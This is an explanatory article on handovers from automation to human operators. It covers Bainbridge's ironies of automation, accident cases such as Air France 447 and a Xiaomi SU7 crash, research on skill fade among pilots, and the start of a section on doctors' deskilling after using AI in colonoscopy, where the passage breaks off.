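# Handover from automation to a human operator: why occasional intervention fails and how to design for it

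## What is a handover, and why is it hard?

A handover is the transfer of control, or of a single decision, from an automated system to a person. Handovers happen wherever a machine can do most of a job but not all of it, such as on flight decks, in chemical plants, cars and hospitals, and more recently in software that carries out tasks on a computer. The takeover is the person's side of a handover. It begins when the person notices a need to act and ends when control is stable.

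Suppose a car is steering and braking by itself on a motorway while the driver types on a laptop. It reaches a stretch where the painted edge lines have faded, and the software cannot place the car in its lane without them. A chime sounds as a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume control. The driver has to hear it, put the laptop aside, look up, work out what the surrounding traffic is doing and take the wheel. The time budget is the time between the chime and the moment when harm occurs if nobody acts. If the driver does nothing, the car may carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, meaning that it stops or reaches some other safer state.

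Drivers can have their hands on the wheel well before they understand the situation around them. Wintersberger, Green and Riener (2017), in *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, call a handover "sufficient" once the driver is physically able to steer and control speed, and "full" only once the driver also fully understands the situation. They point out that most experiments stop timing at the first physical reaction. Many also report an average or a minimum time, but a designer who cares about safety needs to know how long it takes the drivers who are slow to take over.

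The terminology is also inconsistent. *When terminology hinders research* (Maggi, Romano and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 papers and found that they used "takeover" and "handover" sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for different things. A much-cited 2013 study by Gold and colleagues used "take-over time" for the amount of warning the driver receives, while a 2020 international standard uses it for the time the driver takes to respond. A "takeover time of seven seconds" could mean either, so the figure means little unless the reader knows when timing started and stopped.

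### Kinds of handover

Either the human or the automation can start a handover. Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, classify transitions by whether the change is required, who initiates it and who is in control afterwards. Three of their six types leave the driver in control. In the first, the driver chooses to drive. In the second, the automation initiates the change, as with the faded lines. In the third, the driver has to step in because the car is about to do something wrong and has given no signal, which only works if the driver was already watching.

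The amount of warning varies just as much. Some handovers are scheduled. A car that drives itself only on motorways has to return control at the exit, which its software can predict many kilometres ahead. Wintersberger and colleagues complain that researchers have neglected scheduled handovers in favour of imminent ones, although scheduled handovers would occur on every trip with early motorway systems. A driver warned too early may ignore the warning at first and respond when they choose. Faded lane lines allow only short notice. Sometimes the driver gets no warning because the automation fails outright or fails without triggering an alarm.

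Handovers also differ in how much they transfer. The person may take over steering, speed and watching the road all at once. A smaller handover transfers one decision, as when a software agent stops until somebody approves a payment. In the smallest, the person only answers a question. A robotaxi waiting behind a parked lorry might send its camera picture to a distant worker, who replies that the lorry is not going to move. This is called remote assistance, and the taxi controls its own driving throughout. In remote driving, the distant person steers, accelerates and brakes the vehicle directly. SAE International, the engineering body behind the standard vocabulary of driving automation, added terms for remote support only in its 2021 revision, according to its *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021).

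### Controlling, supervising and being on call

The difficulty of a takeover depends a good deal on what the person was doing beforehand. In continuous control, the person performs the task throughout, with or without assistance. In supervision, the automation performs the task, but the person must watch and step in unprompted. In intermittent intervention, the automation performs the task and signals the person only when it reaches something it cannot handle, so the person is free to do something else in between.

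A person is "out of the loop" when they are neither controlling the system nor following it closely enough to control it. In *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) tried to define this phrase for a working group of university and car-industry researchers. They call a driver "in the loop" when the driver has physical control and is monitoring the situation, and "on the loop" when the driver has given up physical control but is still monitoring. Their definition of "out of the loop" is slightly wider than the usual one because it also includes a driver who holds the wheel but pays no attention. They treat these states as points on a continuum.

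Merat and colleagues tie monitoring to situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined in 1995 as perceiving the things around one, understanding what they mean and projecting what they will do next. Monitoring in this sense requires more than looking at the road, which makes perception possible but does not guarantee it. A driver may see brake lights ahead (perception) without realising that a queue is forming (comprehension), or realise it without foreseeing that the van alongside is about to change lanes (projection).

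The levels of driving automation follow the same divisions. In NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, the US road-safety regulator's public summary, a Level 2 system continuously assists with both steering and speed while the driver remains fully responsible and has to monitor, which is supervision. At Level 3 the system handles all aspects of driving and the driver must be available to take over on request, which is intermittent intervention. At Level 4 the system is fully responsible within a limited service area, and nobody in the car needs to be able to drive. SAE International's *Automated driving* calls the takeover request a "request to intervene" and defines it as a notification that the human driver should promptly begin or resume driving.

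These levels describe what the driver should be doing. To describe what the driver is actually doing, Lu and colleagues gave each driver a monitoring level, alpha, from 0 (for example, asleep at the wheel) to 1 (fully aware of what is going on). When the automation handles both steering and speed, there are three driving states, with alpha equal to 1, between 0 and 1, or equal to 0. The car and its software can be identical in all three. So a Level 2 driver who glances at a phone is no longer supervising as required, and is in a worse position than a Level 3 driver doing the same thing, because the Level 2 system is not guaranteed to request a takeover in time.

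Nearly all the assisted-driving systems on sale are Level 2, including Tesla's Full Self-Driving, according to a February Reuters report in TimesLIVE, *Carmakers advance 'eyes-off' driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (2026). Some carmakers are retreating from Level 3 this year, while others are planning to introduce it. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is withdrawing its system from the 7 Series and expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from two models. Ford plans an eyes-off system for 2028, and General Motors will start with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Some executives and experts told Reuters that passing control back and forth is unworkable or unsafe. The BMW and Mercedes-Benz withdrawals are weak evidence for that view,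 because S&P Global attributes them to high cost, weak demand, narrow operating conditions, slow regulation and the manufacturer's liability while a Level 3 system is driving.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of why takeovers go badly is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It deals mainly with process industries, where operators in a control room keep temperatures, flows and pressures on target, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge starts with designers who think operators are unreliable and try to remove them from the system. These designers still leave operators an arbitrary collection of tasks that they could not work out how to automate, often with little thought given to supporting them. One of these tasks is to take over when the automation cannot handle a situation.

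She begins with physical skill. Experienced operators move a process from one level to another with as few adjustments as possible, and the output moves smoothly to its new value. Beginners overshoot and correct, so the output oscillates around the target. The difference lies in gain and timing, meaning how far to move a control and when, and these deteriorate most when a physical skill goes unused. An expert who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore have become a beginner again, and may set the process oscillating on taking over. Experts also act on a prediction of what the process will do, while someone out of practice has to wait and see what each adjustment did. When a reading looks odd, it is then hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was wrong. Correcting their own errors also adds to operators' work at the worst possible time.

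Operators lose diagnostic skill as well as manual skill. To deal with an unusual fault, an operator has to invent a strategy, which requires a working knowledge of how the process behaves. Bainbridge argues that people retrieve such knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and gives the example of a school subject not thought about since the exam. She adds that people acquire it only by using it and seeing the results, so classroom theory without practical exercises will mostly be neither understood nor remembered. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of 1983, relying on skills they had built up before the automation came, and she worried that their successors would never have had the chance to build them.

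Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs to know what the plant is doing now. Operators in manual control keep track of this in their heads. Along with the readings, they remember the results of their earlier predictions and decisions, which they can use when making the next decision. This understanding takes time to build, and as evidence Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time. If they must act quickly, they have to rely on minimum information, and they can make considered decisions only after they have had time to check and think. Later writers would describe much of this problem as a lack of situation awareness.

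Bainbridge argues that operators cannot be relied on to keep their picture of the system current by watching it constantly. She cites laboratory studies of vigilance, going back to Mackworth's work of 1950, which she reads as showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. This limit matters more for someone monitoring a steady plant at night than for a driver in dense traffic. Automatic alarms therefore have to detect rare faults, but somebody still has to notice when the alarms are broken. Making the operator keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. And when a computer decides faster and on more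 variables than a person could, the operator cannot check its decisions as they are made and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

These weaknesses all matter at once, because the operator is needed when something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions. The person taking over should therefore be more skilled and less busy than average, but for the reasons above is likely to be neither. Bainbridge described it as a paradox that automation leaves the operator with a task that only someone already in control can do.

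Her remedies depend on how fast things go wrong and how easily and cheaply the process can be stopped. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If the process can be left for several minutes while someone works out what is happening, a manual shutdown will do. If failure takes only seconds and comes without warning, a person cannot help and the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. The cases in between are harder. An aircraft in flight, for example, cannot just stop, so a person or an automatic system must stabilise it. An operator may gain time in such cases with responses practised until they are second nature, which takes frequent sessions on a realistic simulator.

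Operators could also get practice on the job. Bainbridge suggests letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, and adds that if this suggestion is laughable, the employer must provide a simulator. But nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so she argues that training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Written procedures cannot cover every case either, and she finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. Operators get plenty of experience in a plant with frequent alarms but almost none in one that rarely needs them. This leads to what Bainbridge says is perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

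She still saw a use for automation. She cited simulator work by Ephrath and Young in which people did better by hand when managing a single control loop, but better with an autopilot in the complex environment of a cockpit. She took this to mean that automatic aid is most useful when the workload is high.

She published a five-page argument that drew on other people's studies, trade practice and an anecdote or two. She ran no experiment to show that the parts combine as she described. Researchers have since tested those parts mostly one at a time, some measuring how skills fade and others how people perform after a period out of the loop. Lu and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that performance after a failure suffers more as the degree of automation rises.

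The evidence for cars was less settled. Lu and colleagues wrote in 2016 that empirical studies had confirmed a likelihood of accidents and near-accidents when drivers suddenly have to resume control. Two years later, Merat and colleagues still described the idea that higher automation makes drivers less involved, and therefore worse at intervening, as a common suggestion without concrete evidence. Both statements can be true, because a sudden takeover can be dangerous before anyone has shown which of Bainbridge's mechanisms is responsible. The mechanism matters because it affects which remedy will help. A motorist who has spent ten minutes on a laptop has lost track of the traffic but can still steer, so a longer warning may be all they need. A longer warning would do little for an airline captain who has watched the instruments faithfully for years but seldom flown by hand, because that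 captain may know exactly what the aircraft is doing but be out of practice at flying it.

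## What went wrong in real handovers?

A takeover can fail because the warning comes too late or gives no reason, because the person misreads the situation or makes the wrong control input, or because somebody is mistaken about who or what has control. Accidents involving an airliner, a drone and two cars illustrate these failures, though the evidence varies in quality. French investigators spent three years on the airliner accident and recovered the flight recorders from the Atlantic. The account of the most recent car crash rests mostly on what the driver told reporters.

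### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Nearly four hours later, the Airbus A330 was cruising at about 35,000 feet on autopilot, with the autothrust system managing its speed. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The co-pilot in the right seat, who was flying, had 2,936 flying hours, and the one in the left seat had 6,547.

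The BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents, concluded in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice crystals had probably blocked an airliner's pitot probes, the small forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings stopped agreeing and the autopilot disconnected. The flight-control software also left its normal mode, which protects against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. From then on the pilots could stall the aircraft by raising the nose too far.

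| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects with a light and a loud alarm. The right-seat pilot says he has the controls and raises the nose. |
| 02:10:10 | The stall warning sounds briefly, twice. |
| 02:10:16 | The left-seat pilot says they have lost the speeds. |
| 02:10:36 | The left-hand speed display becomes valid again. |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. |
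| 02:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea. Everyone on board dies. |

The alarm worked as a takeover request. Both pilots noticed it, and one took the controls within seconds. But it indicated only that the autopilot had disconnected. In the first few seconds, the central warning screen displayed nothing to indicate a problem with the airspeed readings. It showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which the BEA thought could lead a crew to fear flying too fast when the danger was flying too slowly.

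The pilots had more time than they used. BEA simulated the first minute without input from the right-seat pilot and found that the aircraft would have banked gradually to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude, so no large movement of the controls was needed. But the right-seat pilot moved the stick almost from stop to stop to level the wings, and also pulled it back, which raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed. BEA called his inputs abrupt and excessive, and attributed them partly to surprise and partly to a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

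Airbus and Air France's procedure for unreliable airspeed was to switch off the remaining automatic guidance, then set a nose angle and engine thrust known to keep the aircraft level without a speed reading. Both co-pilots had practised this failure in a simulator in the previous six months, but the exercise had not included the string of warning messages that now appeared. The left-seat pilot read the messages aloud. None of them identified the cause, and BEA thought that together they looked like several separate faults. Neither pilot called for the procedure. The left-seat pilot then tried to help by switching the right-hand speed display to another source, which happened to prolong the false reading because the original source was about to recover.

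He did notice the climb, and told his colleague several times to go down. The right-seat pilot agreed and lowered the nose, but never enough to stop the climb. When the long stall warning began, he applied full thrust and kept raising the nose. Neither pilot mentioned the warning. BEA could not rule out that they failed to recognise it, since another alarm had been sounding for 34 of the previous 46 seconds. The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the main display, had also reappeared and was indicating a climb. The right-seat pilot may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast.

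The warning then became misleading. It depends on measurements that the computers reject if the values are outside a plausible range, so it went silent once the stall was deep. About half a minute later the right-seat pilot pushed the nose down, the measurements became valid and the warning came back. A pilot who judged his inputs by the alarm would have concluded that pushing the nose down, which was correct, was a mistake.

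There was also some confusion over who had control. At 02:11:37 the left-seat pilot announced that he was taking over, and his colleague took control back almost immediately without a word. Each pilot on this aircraft has a separate sidestick, and neither can easily see the other's inputs. The aircraft had already stalled by then. BEA's list of causes starts with the airspeed failure and continues with the inputs that destabilised the flight path, the missing procedure and the failure to recognise the stall. The crew's takeover from the automation therefore went wrong within seconds, when they made the destabilising inputs, and for the rest of the flight they did not understand that the aircraft had stalled. By the definition used here, the takeover never finished, because control never became stable.

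### The Xiaomi SU7

The driver of a Xiaomi SU7 had far less time. On the night of 29 March 2025, the electric car was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui, China, using Xiaomi's assisted-driving mode, Navigation on Autopilot. Roadworks had closed part of the road and diverted traffic into another lane. The car hit a concrete barrier and caught fire, and three university students died.

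CarNewsChina's *First fatal accident involving Xiaomi SU7 claims three lives on Chinese highway* (2025) reproduces the timeline Xiaomi published from the car's data. Gizmochina (2025) gives the steering and braking figures.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The driver is using the assisted-driving mode at 116 km/h. |
| 22:28:17 | The car issues a mild distraction warning. |
| 22:36:48 | The car asks the driver to hold the steering wheel. |
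| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle ahead and starts to slow down. |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steers left and brakes at 31%. |
| 22:44:26 | The driver steers slightly right and brakes at 38%. |
| 22:44:26–28 | The car hits the barrier at 97 km/h. |

So the driver had between two and four seconds from the warning to the impact. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* puts the impact three seconds after the driver took over, at the late end of that range. Accounts also differ on who started the transfer. AFP (2025) wrote that the car "handed control to the driver", while in Xiaomi's timeline the driver took it. This difference affects how people assign blame but makes little difference to the time available.

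At the speeds in the log, the car was roughly 60 to 120 metres from the barrier when the warning sounded. A driver who takes one second to react at 116 km/h travels 32 metres before braking, and hard braking on a dry road takes about another 65 metres. A perfect emergency stop might just have worked if the warning came about four seconds before the crash, but could not have worked if it came about two seconds before. The driver reacted promptly, within about a second, but then braked at well below full strength while steering.

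The warning stage failed most clearly. But the driver was meant to be supervising, and an attentive driver might have seen the roadworks well before the software classified the obstacle. The two earlier warnings suggest that the driver's attention had lapsed at least briefly. They are weak evidence about the final seconds, because the later one came more than seven minutes before the crash and the timeline does not show where the driver was looking.

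It is also the manufacturer's account. The log is good evidence for the order of events, but Xiaomi chose which entries to publish, and an independent investigator might weigh the late detection differently. Shen reported for the Chinese news site Jiemian that the authorities in the city of Tongling had set up a special investigation team and that the case was still open.

### The Predator B at Nogales

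In the early hours of 25 April 2006, a pilot at an army airfield in Arizona was flying a Predator B, a large unmanned aircraft, on a patrol for US Customs and Border Protection. The ground station had two nearly identical consoles, and either could be used to fly the aircraft or operate its camera. According to FlightGlobal, a qualified pilot normally flew from one console while a second person operated the camera from the other.

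The flying console locked up, so the pilot moved control of the aircraft to the camera console. Aviation Accident Summaries explains that this was dangerous because the two sets of levers looked the same, but their functions depended on which console was controlling the aircraft. On the flying console, pushing one lever forward opened the engine's fuel valve. The matching lever on the camera console didn't control the valve until the pilot switched consoles. It was in the wrong position at the switch, so the fuel valve closed and the engine stopped. The aircraft came down at about 03:50, some 10 nautical miles from Nogales airport. Nobody was hurt.

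A checklist covered this transfer, and matching the levers before switching would have kept the fuel on. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the pilot's failure to use checklist procedures when switching consoles, according to the probable cause quoted in AIN's *NTSB* (2007). It also cited the absence of a flight instructor from the ground station. The NTSB record lists 3,571 flying hours for the pilot, but only 27 on this type of aircraft. The board also found that the pilot was not proficient in emergency procedures, according to AVweb's *NTSB Cites Range Of Safety Issues In UAV Investigation*. It issued 22 safety recommendations, which suggests that it saw problems well beyond one person's mistake.

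A person was in control before and after this failure, so it was not strictly a handover from automation. It belongs with the others because a machine failure forced somebody to resume control through an unfamiliar set of controls. The pilot knew that something was wrong and who was flying, but not what the second console would command once it took effect. A driver would face a similar problem if the steering wheel were already turned when they got it back.

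### Kyle Shanahan's Tesla

Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, crashed head-on into another car in Palo Alto on 14 July 2026 after his Tesla Model S drifted into the oncoming lane. He suffered a concussion and several broken bones, and the other driver had minor injuries. No full investigation of the crash has become public, and Shanahan's account came out in two parts.

In late July, Kyle Shanahan told reporters that his phone had slid off his lap and that he had looked away from the road for two seconds to find it. The next thing he knew, the airbags hit him. CBS News' *49ers' Kyle Shanahan takes blame for crash* reports that the police confirmed this account and cited nobody. They also admitted that a clerical error in a state database had blamed the other driver.

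At a press conference in August, Shanahan added that the car had been on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance feature, which he had used for nine years. He said he did not know whether it had malfunctioned when he turned round or whether he had "knocked it off". NBC Sports' *Kyle Shanahan says his Tesla was on autopilot before accident* (2026) quotes his remarks at length, and CBS Sports' *49ers' Kyle Shanahan says his car was on autopilot* reports the same uncertainty. A later Carscoops article, *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, reports him as saying that he wrongly assumed the system was on, which is only one of the two possibilities he left open.

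The two possibilities are different kinds of failure. If he switched the system off by accident, perhaps by nudging the wheel as he reached behind him, he had control without knowing it. On a fairly straight road, an assisted car and one that nobody is steering can feel much the same for a second or two. If the system malfunctioned, it was still on, as he believed, but he did not know it was failing, and any warning it gave did not reach him in time. In both cases he had stopped supervising. He took full responsibility for that, and said he used to have "zero worries" at 20 miles an hour on Autopilot. At that speed a car covers about 18 metres in two seconds, enough to cross into the next lane.

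Data from Shanahan's car could probably show whether he or the automation was in control. Investigators used such data after a crash in June, when a Tesla in Katy, Texas, left the road and ran into a house. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but data recovered from the car indicated that he had manually overridden it before the crash. Without comparable data, Shanahan's crash shows only that a driver can be unable to say afterwards who was in control, not that Shanahan was mistaken about it at the time.

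### The handovers that went well

All four of these cases are known because something crashed. When a driver looks up at a chime, takes the wheel and drives on, nobody files a police report, so accident files can show how takeovers fail but not how often.

US crash-reporting rules have this gap. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* explains that carmakers must report a crash if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. They do not have to report when a driver took over and nothing happened. Even the reported crashes are hard to classify as failed handovers. After a fatal collision in Vineland, New Jersey, this August, Tesla reported its driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". That label applies if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so the driver may have taken control before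 the car crossed the median, as UA.News' *Tesla confirms driver-assistance system was active 30 seconds before fatal crash* points out. Tesla withheld its description of the crash as confidential business information.

While investigating Air France 447, BEA studied thirteen other flights on which an A330 or the closely related A340 temporarily lost reliable airspeed readings in the cruise. On all thirteen, the autopilot disconnected without any action by the crew, and the aircraft stayed within its safe limits of speed and altitude. Apart from a few deliberate descents, altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, and every crew later got the autopilot and autothrust back.

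This is good evidence that the handover on Air France 447 was survivable and that most crews who faced it coped, but it gives only a rough idea of the risk. Even if one such handover in five ended in disaster, there would be about a one in eighteen chance of thirteen in a row ending safely. The sample was also not random. BEA chose flights for which it had crew reports and recorded data, so it could not have included a crash without survivors. It also left out several known events for lack of information, and presumably never heard about some others. If those all ended safely, as seems likely, the true share of disasters is lower than a count of the studied flights suggests.

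The thirteen flights are more informative about causes because their crews avoided disaster despite making some of the mistakes described in the Air France 447 report. BEA found no sign that any of the thirteen crews had applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and four of them did not correctly identify the problem. The stall warning went off on nine of the flights. When BEA compared accounts from seventeen events in similar conditions, two of them among the thirteen, it found that many crews had thought the warning inconsistent with what they were seeing. So failure to apply the procedure and distrust of the stall warning cannot by themselves explain why one aircraft crashed and the others did not. The procedure might still have saved Air France 447, since following it would have meant holding a safe nose angle.

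The surviving crews differed mainly in what they did with the controls. They gave priority to the flight path, and either kept a normal cruising attitude or descended. The closest near miss was a 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM, which BEA did not count among the thirteen because it had no crew report. After ice blocked at least two of the probes, both pilots made the same first error as the Air France pilot. They pulled the nose up hard, one of them as far as the stick would go, and set off the stall warning several times. They then corrected the error by pushing the nose firmly down. The four-minute episode was violent, but the aircraft's altitude changed by less than 600 feet.

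This suggests that a person can take over safely without fully understanding the situation, as long as their first actions do no damage and the system stays stable in the meantime. The survival of thirteen airliners is weak evidence about the odds for the SU7's driver, because a car heading for a concrete barrier doesn't have the margin of an aircraft in level cruise.

Measuring how often handovers succeed requires records of ordinary operation as well as accidents. Airlines can get these from line observation studies, in which a trained observer sits in the cockpit on routine flights and notes every malfunction and how the crew dealt with it. For cars, the data may already exist. Xiaomi's log recorded the second at which the driver took over and the steering and braking that followed. Similar logs from journeys that ended safely would show how often drivers take over successfully.

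## How fast do unused skills fade, and what keeps them?

French investigators attributed the abrupt control inputs on Air France 447 partly to a lack of practice flying by hand at high altitude. Researchers can test skill fade, the loss of a learned ability through lack of use, more directly than any other part of Bainbridge's argument. They train people, keep them from practising and test them again later.

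A takeover may need hand-eye skill, procedural memory and diagnosis. Hand-eye skill means reading the instruments or the road and making smooth corrections, such as levelling the wings without overshooting. Procedural memory is remembering the steps of a task and one's place in them, such as which nose angle and thrust to set when the airspeed readings fail. Diagnosis means working out what has gone wrong, often from readings that conflict. The crew of Air France 447 had trouble with all of these, so the accident alone cannot show which of them needed practice most. (Some reviews of skill fade use "procedural skill" for any learned physical action, which is closer to hand-eye skill.)

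### What the pooled experiments found

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 178 results from about 50 articles. In a typical study, researchers trained people to a set standard, then tested them immediately and again after a period without practice. The paper expresses the change as an effect size, d, which is the later average score minus the earlier one, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, so a negative d is a loss. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of −1 means that the average score has fallen to about the 16th percentile of the scores straight after training.

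| Time without practice | Number of results | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

The average over all periods was −0.95. The losses are large, but they don't grow steadily with time. Each row combines different studies of different tasks, so the table is not a forgetting curve for any one skill. The fairly small loss at one to three months may only mean that those studies used tasks that are easier to remember. Half of the results come from the first week, and the figure for more than a year rests on three. (The paper's abstract gives −1.4 for that last period, which does not match the −1.27 in its own results.)

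Skills declined more on cognitive tasks, which involve problem solving and decisions (average d = −1.15), than on physical ones (−0.75). Accuracy also fell much more than speed (d = −1.00 against −0.32). If this carries over to takeovers, a person who is out of practice may respond almost as quickly as before but get the response wrong.

The results are less clear for procedural memory. Earlier studies found that people forget fixed sequences, such as preflight checks, faster than continuous tasks, such as keeping a pointer on a moving target. Arthur and colleagues found the reverse (−0.71 for fixed sequences and −1.04 for continuous tasks). They suspected an artefact, because most of the continuous tasks in their data were also cognitive, and cognitive skills fade more.

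About 88% of the data came from laboratories, where people often learn an artificial task they have no reason to care about. Losses after workplace training seem smaller. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later meta-analysis of 111 results, puts the overall loss at −0.38 and finds no clear linear relationship between the loss and how long the skills went unused.

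*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) covers only skills with a physical component. Tatel first repeated Arthur and colleagues' 1998 analysis using studies from the same era, and found that accuracy had hardly fallen within a week (−0.13, compared with their −1.01 for all kinds of task). Much of the early loss in the table above may therefore come from tasks that depend on remembered facts and reasoning.

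The journal version of this work, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. On average, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without regular use, and speed fell by 0.06. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. Tatel calculates that, at such rates, an average trainee's accuracy would match the 16th percentile of newly trained people after 9 to 12 months.

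These monthly rates are the best general estimates available, but they rely heavily on short experiments. Of the 493 periods of disuse in Tatel's main dataset, 44% were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year. Speed and accuracy are also hard to separate, since a person who feels rusty may slow down to avoid mistakes, which a driver with four seconds to act cannot do.

Thorough initial training helps, but the benefit may not last. A review by the US research organisation MITRE (2021) describes an experiment in which 465 male undergraduates practised a tracking task for either one hour or eight. The researchers retested them after intervals ranging from a day to two years. The eight-hour group tracked better overall, but after two years it did no better than the one-hour group.

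### Pilots who fly with automation

In a classic experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly proficiently on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them again. According to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), well-learned hand-eye skills were surprisingly resistant to forgetting, but the pilots had become significantly worse at recalling the steps of a procedure, tracking which steps remained, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

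Airline pilots seldom stop flying for four months, but they may go years without doing certain tasks themselves. Casner and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots who had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, nearly all in highly automated aircraft. In a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center, the pilots flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (in which the crew abandons a landing and climbs away) with different parts of the automation switched off. A second pilot carried out their instructions but gave no advice.

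The 16 pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact, although only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. During the arrival, pilots flying by hand strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude on 5 of 48 occasions, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pilots did worst in the busy missed approach, missing 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two hand-flying conditions.

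The pilots did worse at navigation. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and follows the route, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacon. All 16 had learned this in training, but none had practised it recently. Fifteen still remembered how to tune the equipment correctly, but seven misjudged the point for abandoning the approach, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no errors. Most of the serious mistakes came from failing to check the chart, work out where the aircraft was and decide what to do next.

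The pilots also had to deal with instrument faults, and the researchers had secretly disabled the system that would have warned them. One fault, a blocked pitot system that made every airspeed reading false, resembled the start of Air France 447. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, and 15 eventually diagnosed the fault. But 15 also followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, which was correct, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots had at most two stall warnings before they resolved the problem, and the rest had 4 to 13.

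About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that some pilots had stopped following what the automation was doing, and so had lost the mental practice that monitoring can provide. That is plausible, but the sample was small, and pilots who are easily distracted may always have been worse at navigating. The researchers also had no earlier test results for these pilots, so the experiment is good evidence of their skills at the time but weaker evidence of how much they had lost.

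Other studies are less reassuring about hand-eye skill. Flight Safety Foundation describes one in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. On average, they flew all five below the standard required for a US airline transport pilot certificate, although they believed they were still highly skilled. This is compatible with the NASA results, because Casner and colleagues counted only errors big enough to matter in operation, and a pilot can fall short of an examiner's standard while still flying safely.

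Recent practice seems to matter more than long experience. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) tested airline pilots' manual flying in a simulator. They measured how the pilots moved the controls as well as how closely the aircraft followed its path, because a pilot may hold the right path only by working much harder. Hand-flying in the few weeks before the test affected performance more than a pilot's total career hours. Casner and colleagues describe the pilots' deficiencies in that study as a degree of "rustiness", with few errors that would have mattered in operation.

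*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016) compared the manual flying of long-haul and short-haul pilots. Long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month, so they have few chances to fly an approach by hand, however many hours they spend in the air. In the study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots, grouped by rank and fleet, flew an instrument approach manually, without a flight director. The long-haul pilots strayed further from the approach path. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying hours or time since flight school.

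The researchers could choose pilots at random but not assign them to fleets at random, and long-haul crews generally fly larger aircraft, so some of the gap may have causes other than practice. Still, the result fits Ebbatson's, and together they suggest that even well-learned hand-eye skill loses precision without regular use. The loss is usually small enough for a pilot to cope on an ordinary approach. The navigation and diagnosis errors in the NASA simulator were more serious, even though those pilots had been flying throughout the year.

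### Doctors who used AI for three months

Doctors who perform colonoscopies face a similar problem. They search live video of the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can now mark suspicious spots as they work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used the AI, so doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these unassisted colonoscopies with those from the three months before the AI was introduced.

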